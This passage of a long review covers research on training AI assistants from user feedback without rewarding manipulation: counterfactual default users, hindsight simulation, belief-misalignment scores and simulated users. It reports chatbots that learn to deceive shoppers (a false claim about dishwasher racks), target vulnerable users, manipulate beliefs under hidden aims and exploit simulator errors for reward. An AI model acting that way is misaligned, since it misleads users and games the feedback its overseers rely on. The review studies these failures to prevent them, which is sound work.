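Ratings from calm users may be a poor guide to how an angry user would have rated a reply if they had been calm. Calm users ask different questions, and they may also differ from angry users in patience, expertise or what they have at stake. If almost no calm users ask for help with a wrongly cancelled order, a developer has few ratings to compare for that request.

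Features of the replies can also be too closely correlated to separate. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar defined a reward that was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. They trained reward models on data in which the two qualities were correlated to different degrees, then tested them on replies where the correlation was negative. Accuracy on these replies was 64.5% with no correlation in training and 59.7% with a correlation of 0.6, which is close to the 0.63 in the full dataset. The models trained at 0.6 were 67.8% accurate on new replies that resembled their training data.

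Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning prompts and replies at random to a representative group of people. That would remove the confounding, but people would be rating answers to questions they never asked, which would lose much of the appeal of user feedback. A company could keep the users' own prompts and randomise only the replies. This would show how the people who write a certain prompt react to each reply on average, though not how they would react in a different mood or with different beliefs.

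### Users who misread their own experience

Watching someone behave consistently for a long time may not show whether they are acting on what is good for them or on a biased view of it. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove this for a simple model called a multi-armed bandit. A user repeatedly chooses among several options, each of which succeeds with a fixed but unknown probability. The user starts with beliefs about these probabilities and updates them after each result. Before each choice, they draw a plausible success rate for every option from their current beliefs, then choose the option with the highest draw. An observer sees only the user's choices.

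Now suppose the user has a *static* bias, meaning that they misperceive results at a constant rate whatever they already believe. They recognise a success with probability *u* and mistake a failure for a success with probability *v*. An option that really succeeds at rate μ then appears to succeed at rate

$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu)$$

If *u* is 1 and *v* is 0.5, options that succeed 40% and 80% of the time look like options that succeed 70% and 90% of the time. An unbiased user whose options actually succeeded 70% and 90% of the time would make each choice with the same probability, however long the observer watched. So an observer who doesn't know the true success rates can't use choices alone to tell the two users apart any better than by tossing a coin. In simulations, standard classifiers given up to 800 choices were right 50% of the time.

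With an assistant, the user's choice might be whether to follow its advice again. A user who keeps coming back may be getting good advice or remembering bad advice as good.

Intervention can reveal a different bias, confirmation bias, which Biechy and colleagues model as a tendency to overlook failures that grows with the user's confidence in an option. A user with this bias can settle on a poor option forever. To detect it, the observer makes an option the user already trusts fail several times in a row. An unbiased user switches to another option, while a biased user mostly overlooks the failures and keeps choosing the same one. If the user starts out confident enough, some finite run of failures lets the observer identify the bias from the next choice, with as small a chance of error as the observer likes.

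In simulations, 16 rounds were enough to separate biased from unbiased users almost completely when the observer also forced the choice of option. When users chose freely, it took 27 rounds, but an unbiased user faced about 10 forced failures instead of 16. The biased user in these runs was an extreme case who, at the starting level of confidence, would have noticed only about one failure in 3,600. The test also detected much weaker biases, though the weakest did not show within 600 rounds.

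Forced failures don't expose every static bias. A biased user who sometimes overlooks a success but never mistakes a failure for one (*v* = 0) still behaves exactly as an unbiased user would. Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions would work when *v* is above zero, and whether passive observation could ever detect confirmation bias. They tested no human users. They say that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in practice and that fabricating outcomes should be prohibited.

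An assistant has more evidence than this observer, because people describe their experiences in words. In the simulations, an observer who saw the true results could tell the two kinds of user apart. But even a perfect test for bias would only show which kind of user someone is, not what that user would have believed after a different reply.

### The recanting witness

*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) shows which path-specific effects a company could learn if it could run any experiment, including ones that set a user's beliefs or decisions directly.

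Take a cause X, an outcome Y, and a diagram in which someone has marked some arrows as approved. A node W, other than X, is a recanting witness if all of the following hold:

- an approved path leads from X to W
- an approved path leads from W to Y
- another path leads from W to Y that includes an excluded arrow

Experiments can determine the path-specific effect if the diagram contains no recanting witness and no hidden factor influences two or more of its variables. If the diagram does contain a recanting witness, no set of experiments can determine the effect without further assumptions. The name compares W to a witness who changes their testimony, because W must act as if X had one value on the approved path and another on the excluded path.

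Farquhar and colleagues cite this theorem, but a stray negation in their sentence reverses it, so that the effect would be unidentifiable exactly when no such node exists. Their example and conclusion follow the correct version, which *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) also gives.

Avin and colleagues illustrate the theorem with AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS. In their diagram, AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Both treatments affect survival. Pneumonia also affects survival directly, but headaches don't. Suppose a researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. Pneumonia would have to affect survival as if the patient had taken AZT, and affect the use of antibiotics as if they hadn't, so it is a recanting witness. The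 same question about painkillers has an answer. Headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so the researcher can exclude the whole path from AZT through headaches without creating a recanting witness.

In a conversation, the user's belief becomes a recanting witness when a developer lets it affect the decision but not the rating. The same belief must then take two values, what the user believes after the actual reply on the approved path through the decision, and what the user would have believed after the default reply on the excluded path through the user's appraisal. Holding beliefs at their default everywhere avoids the conflict but removes the reward for teaching.

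Excluding only mood doesn't avoid the problem either if beliefs affect mood. A user who learns that their tumour is benign feels better because of that belief. The belief then affects the decision both along an approved path and along an excluded path through mood.

In a longer chat, the user's next message is also a witness. Suppose the assistant asks what went wrong, and the user writes three paragraphs about a landlord. The message can affect the rating through an approved path, by giving the assistant the facts it needs for a good answer. It can also affect the rating through an excluded path, because writing it may make the user angrier. To score the assistant's question, the developer would need the message the user actually wrote for the approved path, and the message they would have written after the default reply for the excluded path.

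Experiments may not be enough even when the diagram has no witness, because users' traits influence their beliefs, moods, decisions and ratings. The theorem guarantees that experiments are enough only if the developer measures the relevant traits.

### Two populations that no experiment can tell apart

An invented example shows why more data can't solve the problem. A user reads reply 1 or reply 0 and then either believes an investment is safe or doesn't. Users invest if and only if they believe it is safe. They complain only if they have invested without believing this.

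In the *steady* population, half the users believe the claim whichever reply they read, and the other half never believe it. In the *changeable* population, half believe it only after reply 1, and the other half only after reply 0.

Researchers who assign replies at random will find that half of each group believes the claim and invests, and that nobody complains. They will find this in both populations, for both replies. They could go further and set people's decisions or beliefs by force, but the share of users who complain would still be the same in both populations:

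| What the researchers set | Steady population | Changeable population |
|---|---|---|
| The reply | 0 | 0 |
| The reply, and everyone invests | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The reply, and nobody invests | 0 | 0 |
| The belief, either way | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone invests, and nobody believes the claim | 1 | 1 |

Now let the decision follow reply 1, while the belief that governs complaints follows reply 0. Write *B*(1) and *B*(0) for a user's belief after each reply, with 1 for believing the claim and 0 for not believing it. The user complains if they would have invested after reply 1 but would not have believed the claim after reply 0, so the share who complain is

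$$P\big(B(1)=1,\;B(0)=0\big)$$

Nobody in the steady population fits that description, because each user's belief is the same after either reply. In the changeable population, half the users fit it. No user complains only under reply 0, so the path-specific effect of reply 1 is 0 in the steady population and 0.5 in the changeable one.

The path-specific effect depends on how often the same person would hold a belief whether given reply 0 or reply 1, but an experiment can measure only how common the belief is after each reply. Avin and colleagues prove their theorem with a similar pair of models, which give the same results in every experiment but different values, 1 and 5/6, for the probability in question.

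### Assumptions and bounds that help

A developer can get an answer by assuming how a user's belief after reply 0 relates to their belief after reply 1. One option is to assume that reply 1 never stops anyone from holding a belief they would have held after reply 0. The effect is then the difference between the shares of users who hold the belief after each reply, which is 0 here. That answer is correct for the steady population but not for the changeable one. The assumption would also be risky for an assistant, since a hard sell can persuade one customer and make another suspicious.

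A designer could instead assume that a user's belief after one reply is unrelated to their belief after the other. That gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is wrong for both populations. Farquhar and colleagues point out that designers can make such an assumption in simulated environments, where they control how the users work.

The problem also disappears if the effects of the belief and the decision on the rating add up. The average effect of each then depends only on its own average, and it no longer matters which beliefs go together in one person. Avin and colleagues note that their theorem does not apply to linear models. But the effects of advice are rarely additive. For example, believing that a television has 8K resolution raises a shopper's opinion of her purchase only if she bought that television.

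Without any such assumption, a developer can still work out the range within which the answer must lie. If a share *p*₁ of users believe the claim after reply 1 and a share *p*₀ believe it after reply 0, then

$$\max(0,\;p_1-p_0)\;\le\;P\big(B(1)=1,\,B(0)=0\big)\;\le\;\min(p_1,\;1-p_0)$$

For the two populations, the range is 0 to 0.5, which includes both answers. But if 90% of users believe a lie and only 20% would have believed it after the default reply, the range is 0.7 to 0.8, narrow enough to be useful. Bounds are therefore more useful when a reply changes most people's minds than when its influence is subtle.

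*Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* (2021) gives a general method for approximating the tightest possible bounds from any mix of experimental and observational data, given a causal diagram in which each observed variable has finitely many values. Such bounds can be wide, and in a medical example in *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015), wide bounds included zero effect. One extra fact about how the actual and counterfactual worlds are related can narrow such a range considerably, according to *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026). However, observational data can't fully determine this relationship, so researchers have to justify their assumptions about it on scientific grounds or try several versions.

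### Borrowing another user's belief

Statisticians have also proposed changing the question to one that experiments can answer. In *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, Le, Tu and colleagues (2026) examine a method that replaces one of the witness's two conflicting values with a random draw, called a recanting twin, from similar people. For an assistant, this would mean judging a user's decision by the belief of a similar user who had received the default reply.

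The resulting effect is zero whenever the path affects no one. It matches the true path-specific effect in additive models like those described above, and Le and colleagues derive bounds on the error when the outcome is a yes or no. But it can miss real effects. In the investment example, belief is equally common after either reply, so the resulting effect is zero for both populations, even though the path does affect half of the changeable users.

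Le and colleagues simulated cases in which a path could help some people and harm others. In four of their scenarios, the substitute ranked the paths differently from the true effects in 37.5% to 59.7% of settings. For the path that corresponds to a belief acting through a decision, it had the wrong sign in 18% to 37% of settings. Rankings tended to disagree more often when the witness's values under the two treatments were negatively correlated, as they are in the changeable population, but nobody can observe that correlation.

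A company could implement this substitute with real people. One user would read the advice and act on it, and a similar user who had read only the default reply would rate the decision. The assistant would then gain nothing by changing the first user's opinion of their purchase, because someone else would be judging it. However, the second user may know too little to judge well, like the shopper who thinks either television is equally likely to have 8K.

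Being unable to identify how the user would have reacted to a different reply seems to harm the quality of the advice more than the safety argument. Farquhar and colleagues note that even an inaccurate estimate of the default state removes the control incentive, provided the estimate doesn't depend on what the assistant did. But with an inaccurate estimate, the objective may still reward the wrong replies for other reasons.

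An error of this kind would also be hard to discover. No user ever acts on one belief while judging by another that they would have formed after a different reply, so no observation can contradict the estimate. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) relates path-specific effects to components of the treatment that experiments could set. Where there is no recanting witness, a path-specific effect equals the effect of an ordinary intervention in an expanded diagram, which has a separate component for each arrow leaving the treatment. A developer who wants scores that experiments can check could keep to objectives without a recanting witness, such as rating a reply's content while holding its manner fixed, provided that content and manner can vary separately. This would rule out objectives that use one belief for the user's decision and another for their rating.

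### Which default user is right?

A developer who could see exactly how every user would have turned out after every possible reply would still have to decide which of those people should do the rating.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces the problem with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant can't satisfy both requests. If its training rewards it for her future satisfaction, it may learn to soothe her worries about her health until she is content with eating badly.

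In Carroll and colleagues' model, a person has a changing cognitive state θ, which covers beliefs, preferences and emotions. Each state comes with its own reward function, R with the subscript θ, which may value the same action differently. The model compares eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgment counts:

| Objective | Who judges each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that moment | Rewards turning people into someone easier to please |
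| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores earlier objections to the influence |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early wants and still cause harmful changes |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people change for the better |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often allows nothing except inaction |
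| Myopic reward | The person at that moment, with no regard for later steps | Limits what the system can do and still rewards quick influence such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often allows nothing except inaction |

Carroll and colleagues test these objectives on small invented examples. In one, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The original Bob values the step that converts him at −100, but the converted Bob values each further conspiracy at +100. Real-time reward therefore favours converting him whenever the system plans more than two steps ahead. Final reward favours it even with a single step, because only the converted Bob's values count. Ordinary training on human ratings resembles final reward in that people judge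 a reply after it has affected them.

Path-specific objectives correspond to other rows of the table. Freezing the user's state at its starting value is equivalent to the initial-reward objective. That protects Bob if he starts out with ordinary views. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the optimal policy under this objective is to keep him one, and to convert him back if he changes his mind by chance.

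Using the state the user would have reached under a default amounts to natural shifts reward, which is where Carroll and colleagues place the proposal by Farquhar and colleagues. In symbols, the system maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\sum_{\theta}P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_{\theta}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

where π is the system's policy and π with the subscript "noop" is a policy of doing nothing. At each time *t*, the formula takes the states the person might have been in if the system had done nothing, and weights their judgments of the move from situation *s* by action *a* according to how likely each state would have been. It lets people grow out of their early wants, but only in ways they would have done anyway.

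A path-specific objective can still lead to changes the person comes to regret. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life. Left alone, he keeps the dream and does nothing about it. An assistant that aims to satisfy this counterfactual Derek will push the real Derek into poetry and keep him there, even though he is miserable. By Farquhar and colleagues' definition, the assistant has no incentive to change Derek's tastes, since it gets no credit for that change. Its incentive is to get him to write poetry, and his tastes change as a side effect.

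"Doing nothing" is also hard to define in practice, as Carroll and colleagues admit. When an airline customer asks whether to take a voucher or a refund and gets no answer, they might ring a friend, search the web or accept the voucher, and each possibility leads to a different default user. Taking the default from an older model brings in that model's faults. Suppose the older model would have told someone that their business plan was brilliant. If beliefs are among the things held at their default, the counterfactual user already thinks the plan is brilliant. They may give a candid reply a low rating, and training will then discourage candour.

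ParetoUD tries to avoid choosing between versions of a person. It allows a policy π only if every version the person could become would be at least as happy with it as with inaction:

$$EU_{\theta}(\pi)\;\ge\;EU_{\theta}(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every reachable }\theta$$

Here *EU* is the total reward that version θ expects from the policy. Among the policies that pass, the objective picks one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. This allows influence when every version would welcome it, as they might with a good language lesson. But each version has a veto, and in Bob's case only inaction passes. If a user could become so attached to a false belief that they would hate to be corrected, that possible self could block the correction.

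These cases prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows every reward function and how it changes, so they describe the difficulties that remain after the estimation problem is solved. They find that none of the eight objectives avoids both unwanted influence and excessive caution.

More data about users wouldn't settle the choice, because two users can have the same rewards, changing in the same way, and still call for opposite answers. Bob's rewards could equally belong to a man who dreads exercise until someone gets him started and then loves it. Many people would want the assistant to push that man and leave Bob alone.

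The person's own view of the change might distinguish these cases. The reluctant exerciser may wish that he enjoyed running, and Alice, in her original request, told the assistant which of her future selves to obey. The reward functions Carroll and colleagues use can't directly represent such wishes, because they evaluate the assistant's actions and not the shift from one set of preferences to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model to include preferences about that shift.

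## Can a simulated user or outcome fill the gap?

A developer who replaces the user with a program can see how the same simulated person reacts to two different replies, which no log records. The program reads reply 1, then returns to its starting state with the same random numbers and reads reply 0. If the program reacts as people do, the developer can then calculate the path-specific score with simple arithmetic.

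Experiments can only partly check that. The steady and changeable populations in the investment example give the same results in every experiment. A developer could therefore build a simulator of the steady one, find that it matches all the data from real users, and compute an effect of 0 when the true effect is 0.5. A simulator always gives an answer, but that answer depends on its designer's assumption about how one person's two reactions are related.

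Two methods require less of the simulator because it doesn't have to simulate the counterfactual user's opinion. One simulates what happens after the user acts on the advice. The other simulates a listener and compares the listener's beliefs with known facts.

### Feedback after a simulated outcome

Liang and colleagues developed the first method, which they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In their shopping task it works as follows:

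1. A simulated customer with a requirement, such as 8K resolution, talks to a chatbot that can see the features of three products.
2. The customer buys one of the products or nothing.
3. A world model, which is a model that predicts what happens next, works out the result, such as whether the television really has 8K.
4. The customer learns the result, then says whether this chatbot or another store's gave better service.
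5. The developer trains the chatbot on these preferences.

Ordinary feedback leaves out the third step, so it measures the foresight value described earlier. Feedback given after the outcome comes closer to measuring the hindsight value.

The world model must not receive the conversation as input. If it did, the chatbot could write that set X has 8K, the world model might treat that as fact and simulate a happy owner, and the chatbot would again be rewarded for lying. When the world model is a language model, the developer can leave the conversation out of its prompt. Farquhar and colleagues set the same condition for the default state.

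In the causal diagram, hindsight feedback blocks the direct path from the customer's belief to the rating, because the customer no longer has to guess how good the purchase was. It keeps the path from belief through decision to outcome, so good advice is still rewarded.

The block is incomplete because customers can still see the conversation when they rate it, so flattery can still raise the rating by improving their mood. Customers also learn only about the product they bought, which Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight, and those who buy nothing learn nothing new.

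In one of the paper's failure cases, a chatbot trained with partial hindsight exploits this gap. A customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both have them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot says that only A qualifies. The customer buys A, finds that the racks adjust, and has no reason to complain. On the paper's utility scale, which divides the lowest suitable price by the price paid, the purchase is worth 0.81 instead of 1. Oracle hindsight, which reveals the facts about every option, would have exposed the deception.

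The simulated future also has to be long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator sees *N* steps ahead, the comparison between two chatbots is off by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r-\underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

where γ is the discount applied to each later step and the bracket is the gap between the best and worst reward in one step. With γ = 0.9 and a gap of 1, the bound is 9 for *N* = 0, about 1.1 for *N* = 20 and 0.05 for *N* = 50. A transplant patient who skips a day of medication needs a long simulation, since the first day may go well. The bound assumes that the simulation is accurate, however, and a medical future is harder to simulate the further it runs.

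### What hindsight did for shoppers

Liang and colleagues first tested the chatbots on simulated shoppers, then recruited 200 people for ten shopping scenarios. The participants chose questions to ask a chatbot, decided what to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
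|---|---|---|
| Simulated shoppers: satisfaction (−1 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Simulated shoppers: true utility (−1 to 1) | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| Real people: rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Real people: rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real people: true utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Real people: regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The simulated shoppers and the real people used different models, so the two halves of the table aren't directly comparable. Only an unsuitable purchase has negative utility, at −1, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of the simulated shoppers bought something that didn't meet their requirement. Nearly all of them were delighted with the chatbot when they rated it.

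The real people's first ratings of the two chatbots hardly differed, so a company that ran a live trial and counted ratings at the end of each chat would have found no reason to prefer either one.

The team repeated the simulated experiment with restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Each domain had ten categories, such as Italian food or data science, and every option had a price and eight features. Training on immediate feedback again raised satisfaction and lowered true utility, while hindsight raised utility.

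Some of the honesty carried over to other tasks. On a set of hallucination tests, a model trained only on shopping averaged 0.50 with hindsight and 0.43 with immediate feedback, while the original model averaged 0.44. On a sycophancy test, where lower is better, the hindsight model scored 0.667, the immediate-feedback model 0.700 and the original 0.685. The differences are small, but immediate feedback made both scores worse.

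The world model doesn't have to be very good in this setting, where the outcome depends on listed features. True utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12 when the 7-billion-parameter chatbot model simulated outcomes instead of the 70-billion-parameter model used for the main results. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the world model do little to encourage deception, because the chatbot can't influence them. But a chatbot can benefit from an error it didn't cause, by steering people towards whatever the world model overrates. In the earlier example with two televisions, a world model that wrongly listed X as the 8K set would score the lie at 0.9 and the truth at −1.

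To check the simulated customer, the researchers gave each of ten scenarios to 30 people. The simulated customer preferred the same store as the majority in all ten, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. This suggests that it represents typical customers well, but agreement with the majority can't show whether it captures the few people who react differently. Those few matter because the assistant in Williams and colleagues' experiments learned to target just 2% of its users.

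### Scoring what the listener ends up believing

A developer who knows the facts can skip the outcome and score the user's beliefs directly. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, by Abdulhai and colleagues, introduces a measure called belief misalignment:

$$R_{\text{misalignment}}=\frac{\lVert\phi-b_n\rVert_1-\lVert\phi-b_0\rVert_1}{n}$$

Here φ is a list of facts, each 1 if true and 0 if false. The listener's beliefs about the same facts are *b*₀ before the conversation and *b*ₙ after the speaker's *n* utterances. The double bars add up the differences between two lists, so the formula gives how much the listener's total error increases per utterance.

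Suppose a house is big, has a backyard and stands in a quiet neighbourhood, but has no garage and no basement. A buyer who assumes it has all five features starts with two false beliefs. A seller who corrects both in three utterances scores (0 − 2)/3 = −0.67. If instead the buyer likes lively streets, and the seller leaves both errors uncorrected and persuades the buyer that the neighbourhood is noisy, the score is (3 − 2)/3 = 0.33.

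A seller who never mentions the garage or the basement and changes nothing else scores 0. Under this measure, that silence is worse than correcting the buyer but doesn't count as deception, since the buyer was already wrong. Because the formula divides by the number of utterances, a seller could also shrink the penalty by adding utterances. The lie about the neighbourhood scores 0.33 over three utterances and 0.1 over ten.

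This measure rewards the assistant for making the user's beliefs more accurate, whereas a path-specific objective holds those beliefs at a default. It applies where the designer can write down which beliefs are right, so the beliefs are not subtle in Farquhar and colleagues' sense.

Abdulhai and colleagues used the measure in four kinds of simulated dialogue. In the first, a seller invites a buyer to view a house. In the second, a nutritionist advises a patient on having more energy. In the third, a charity worker asks for up to $2 from someone who may not know that only 65% of donations reach children, compared with over 80% at rival charities. In the fourth, two negotiators divide books, hats and balls without knowing how much the other values each item. Twenty people rated 60 of the dialogues for deception. Their ratings correlated more strongly with belief misalignment (0.79) than with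 the number of deceptive utterances (0.67) or false ones (0.61).

The paper reports that language models deceive in about 26% of dialogue turns without being instructed to, and that models trained on human feedback deceive at an average rate of 43%. These figures measure different things. The 26% matches the average share of utterances that a judge model labeled deceptive. The 43% matches the average belief-misalignment score across the four tasks, after the researchers rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, so it isn't a share of utterances.

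The rescaling also makes the second figure hard to interpret. In the house task, raw scores generally ran from −1 to 0.5. If the researchers mapped that range evenly onto 0 to 1, a buyer whose beliefs got neither better nor worse would score 0.67. The average for that task was 0.42, which would mean the typical buyer ended up better informed than before.

The training result is easier to interpret because it compares models on one scale. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B on the house task with a penalty for belief misalignment. The trained model's misalignment score was 0.11, compared with 0.42 for the untuned model it started from and 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version, which is 77.6% lower than the latter. Task reward fell from about 0.52 to 0.40, so the more honest seller seems to have secured fewer viewings, although the scores varied widely between dialogues. Instructing a model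 to be truthful was less dependable, and it raised the misalignment score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama from 0.68 to 0.75.

The method needs a complete list of the relevant facts and a listener whose beliefs a program can read, and most conversations provide neither. The paper's formal model assumes a naive listener, who takes every stated fact as very probably true. A language model estimates what that listener believes after each utterance. Abdulhai and colleagues note that the measure can overstate deception if the listener reads too much into minor cues, and understate it if the listener is sceptical. An assistant trained on naive listeners may also inform real people badly, since many discount what a seller tells them.

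### Predicting how real people change their minds

A better simulated listener would have to predict how a particular person's belief changes in a particular conversation. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) tested how well language models do this.

The participants were 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each chose an everyday question, such as "Should I start investing?", and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. Before and after the conversation, they rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100. For investing, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

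Across six conditions, GPT-4o had a harmful hidden aim, a hidden aim meant to benefit the user, or no hidden aim, and its replies were either generic or tailored to the person's profile. When it had a hidden aim, it also had manipulative tactics. People who faced a harmful aim had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief.

The researchers gave four models the transcript, the statement and the first rating, and asked them to predict the second rating. The predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46, so they contained some information about the real changes, but the predictions were poor in absolute terms. People's ratings moved up or down by an average of 15.7 points, so always predicting no change would have given an average error of 15.7 points.

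| Model, without the person's profile | Correlation with the real change | Average error, in points | Average bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.44 | 16.6 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 | −0.1 |

GPT-4o beat that forecaster by little more than a point, and two of the models did slightly worse than the forecaster. Adding the person's age, income, personality scores and moral values helped DeepSeek but made little difference to the others.

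Large errors about individuals would matter less if they averaged out over many users. A constant bias would also do no harm, because it cancels when a developer compares two replies. But Llama overestimated belief change more when the hidden aim was harmful. A bias that varies with the kind of reply remains in the difference between replies, which is what training acts on.

All four models predicted worst when GPT-4o used tailored replies for a beneficial aim, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.34. GPT-4o's best correlation, 0.54, came with tailored replies and a harmful aim. Shen and colleagues suggest that change is easier to predict when the persuasion is more overt. If so, a simulator would be least reliable on subtle influence, where a developer most needs it. The researchers also tested nine scores from existing tools for detecting manipulation and persuasion. Eight had almost no correlation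 with how much people's views changed, and the ninth, an overall persuasiveness rating, had a correlation of only 0.14.

A path-specific score asks for more than this test did, because it also needs a prediction for the conversation that didn't happen.

### Do simulated users behave like people?

Williams and colleagues needed simulated users only to show what an assistant could learn, but a company that trains its product on simulated users needs them to react as its customers would. Most simulated users are just language models prompted to play a person.

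*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) recorded people's beliefs after every message in a four-turn debate with GPT-5. About half of the people barely changed their beliefs. The others changed theirs a lot early on, then drifted part of the way back.

The researchers then used simulated people to compare GPT-5's persuasiveness with that of a program that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false". Two kinds of role-playing model moved further in response to the repetition than to GPT-5, by 8 and 10 points on a 100-point scale. One of them began almost certain that governments should not have the right to censor the internet, at 3 out of 100. GPT-5's arguments left it at 3, while repetition took it to 92. The role-players could also be easier to persuade in one direction than the other.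 One went from 1 to 93 in favour of giving felons the vote back, but when it started at 99 on the same proposition, arguments against it had no effect.

Moore and colleagues built an alternative simulated person whose beliefs are stored outside the language model in a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities. One probability is for the proposition, and three or four are for supporting beliefs. A language model splits each message into separate claims, a fixed rule adjusts the probabilities, and the language model then writes the reply. The simulated person's beliefs shifted less with the repeater than with GPT-5. A judge model gave its conversations 81 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80 for real conversations and about 64 for those of the role-players.

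The network's advantage almost disappeared on a harder test. When the researchers matched simulated people to real ones with similar starting beliefs and compared their final beliefs, the average errors were 0.143 for the network and 0.145 for each of the two role-players. A simulator can therefore seem human to a judge without being much better at predicting what people will believe.

The choice of simulator also changed which persuader looked best. Of six persuaders, the repeater ranked first with one role-player, second with the other, and last with the Bayesian network. The study didn't test bare repetition on people, so there is no human ranking for comparison. But training an assistant on either role-player would encourage it to repeat itself rather than argue.

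Simulated users also give uniformly more positive feedback than real users, according to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which compared 31 simulators with 451 people working through 165 tasks with AI agents. More capable models weren't reliably more lifelike. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) examined 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks. The simulators failed to reproduce some real user behaviors and produced others that real users don't show. Combining two simulators with complementary faults was a first step towards closing the gap.

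Training a simulator on real conversations seems to help more than giving it a better prompt. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant, varying only the simulated user. One simulator was a model told to play a user, and another was the same model after further training on real users' messages to ChatGPT. Judge models scored each conversation.

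When an assistant was trained with a role-playing model as its simulated user, its score with that model rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. Then 283 people wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements with two assistants side by side. They preferred this assistant to the untrained one 51% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with a more realistic simulator, which had learned from real conversations, 58% of the time. Using a larger role-playing model did not clearly improve the assistant, but using a larger simulator trained on real conversations did.

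This is good evidence for grounding simulators in human data, but it measured what people liked at the time, as a thumbs-up does. A simulator that reproduces people faithfully will also reproduce their weakness for flattery, so a developer who maximises its ratings will get the same flattering assistant as one who maximises real ratings.

### What training does to a simulator's errors

A simulator that is accurate on average can still be a poor target for training, because training favors the replies that score highest, and some of those score highest because the simulator overrates them.

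Suppose several candidate replies are equally good, and the simulator misjudges each by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points. If a developer keeps the best-scoring of four candidates, its score will be about 5 points too high on average. With 16 candidates, the excess is about 9 points, which looks like an improvement to the developer even though users don't benefit.

Reinforcement learning can do more damage than this because it finds recurring errors and reinforces the behavior that produces them. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) gives the example of a simulated user who agrees with the assistant's mistakes, so the assistant can earn approval without completing the task. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes an agent trained with a nearly deterministic simulated user. The agent kept scoring well with that user while its real competence at the tasks declined.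 A simulator with more random variation in its replies prevented the decline. Variation reduces the reward for exploiting any single quirk, but it can't remove an error that all the simulated users share.

One test for this is to pair the trained assistant with a simulator it was not trained with. When Suh and colleagues paired the assistant trained on the role-player with a more realistic simulator, its score dropped from 88.5 to 72.9. The assistant trained on the realistic simulator scored 82.5 with that simulator and 88.7 with the role-player. The test is useful but lenient, because the role-player-trained assistant still appeared to have gained 12 points over the untrained assistant, which scored 60.9 with the realistic simulator, while real people noticed no improvement.

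A simulator can also become less accurate as the assistant is trained. A simulator built from old chats has learned how people responded to old assistants, and the new assistant's replies become less like those in the chats as it changes. Suh and colleagues suggest retraining the simulator repeatedly, having it estimate its own uncertainty, and starting short simulations from the middle of real conversations.

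*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats the problem as a game between two players. One trains a policy to exploit the current simulator or reward model as fully as possible, and the other adjusts the simulator so that even the most exploitative policy gains little from the simulator's errors. The developer therefore aims for accuracy on the replies that training will lead the policy to produce, rather than on typical replies. The same precaution would make sense for an overseer who consults simulated continuations before approving a reply, since an assistant can learn to exploit those too.

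Correcting an error requires noticing it, which means showing the suspicious replies to real people and recording what they do. This works for purchases, ratings and stated beliefs, but not for the judgments of a counterfactual user.

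## Does it help to judge each reply before its consequences are known?

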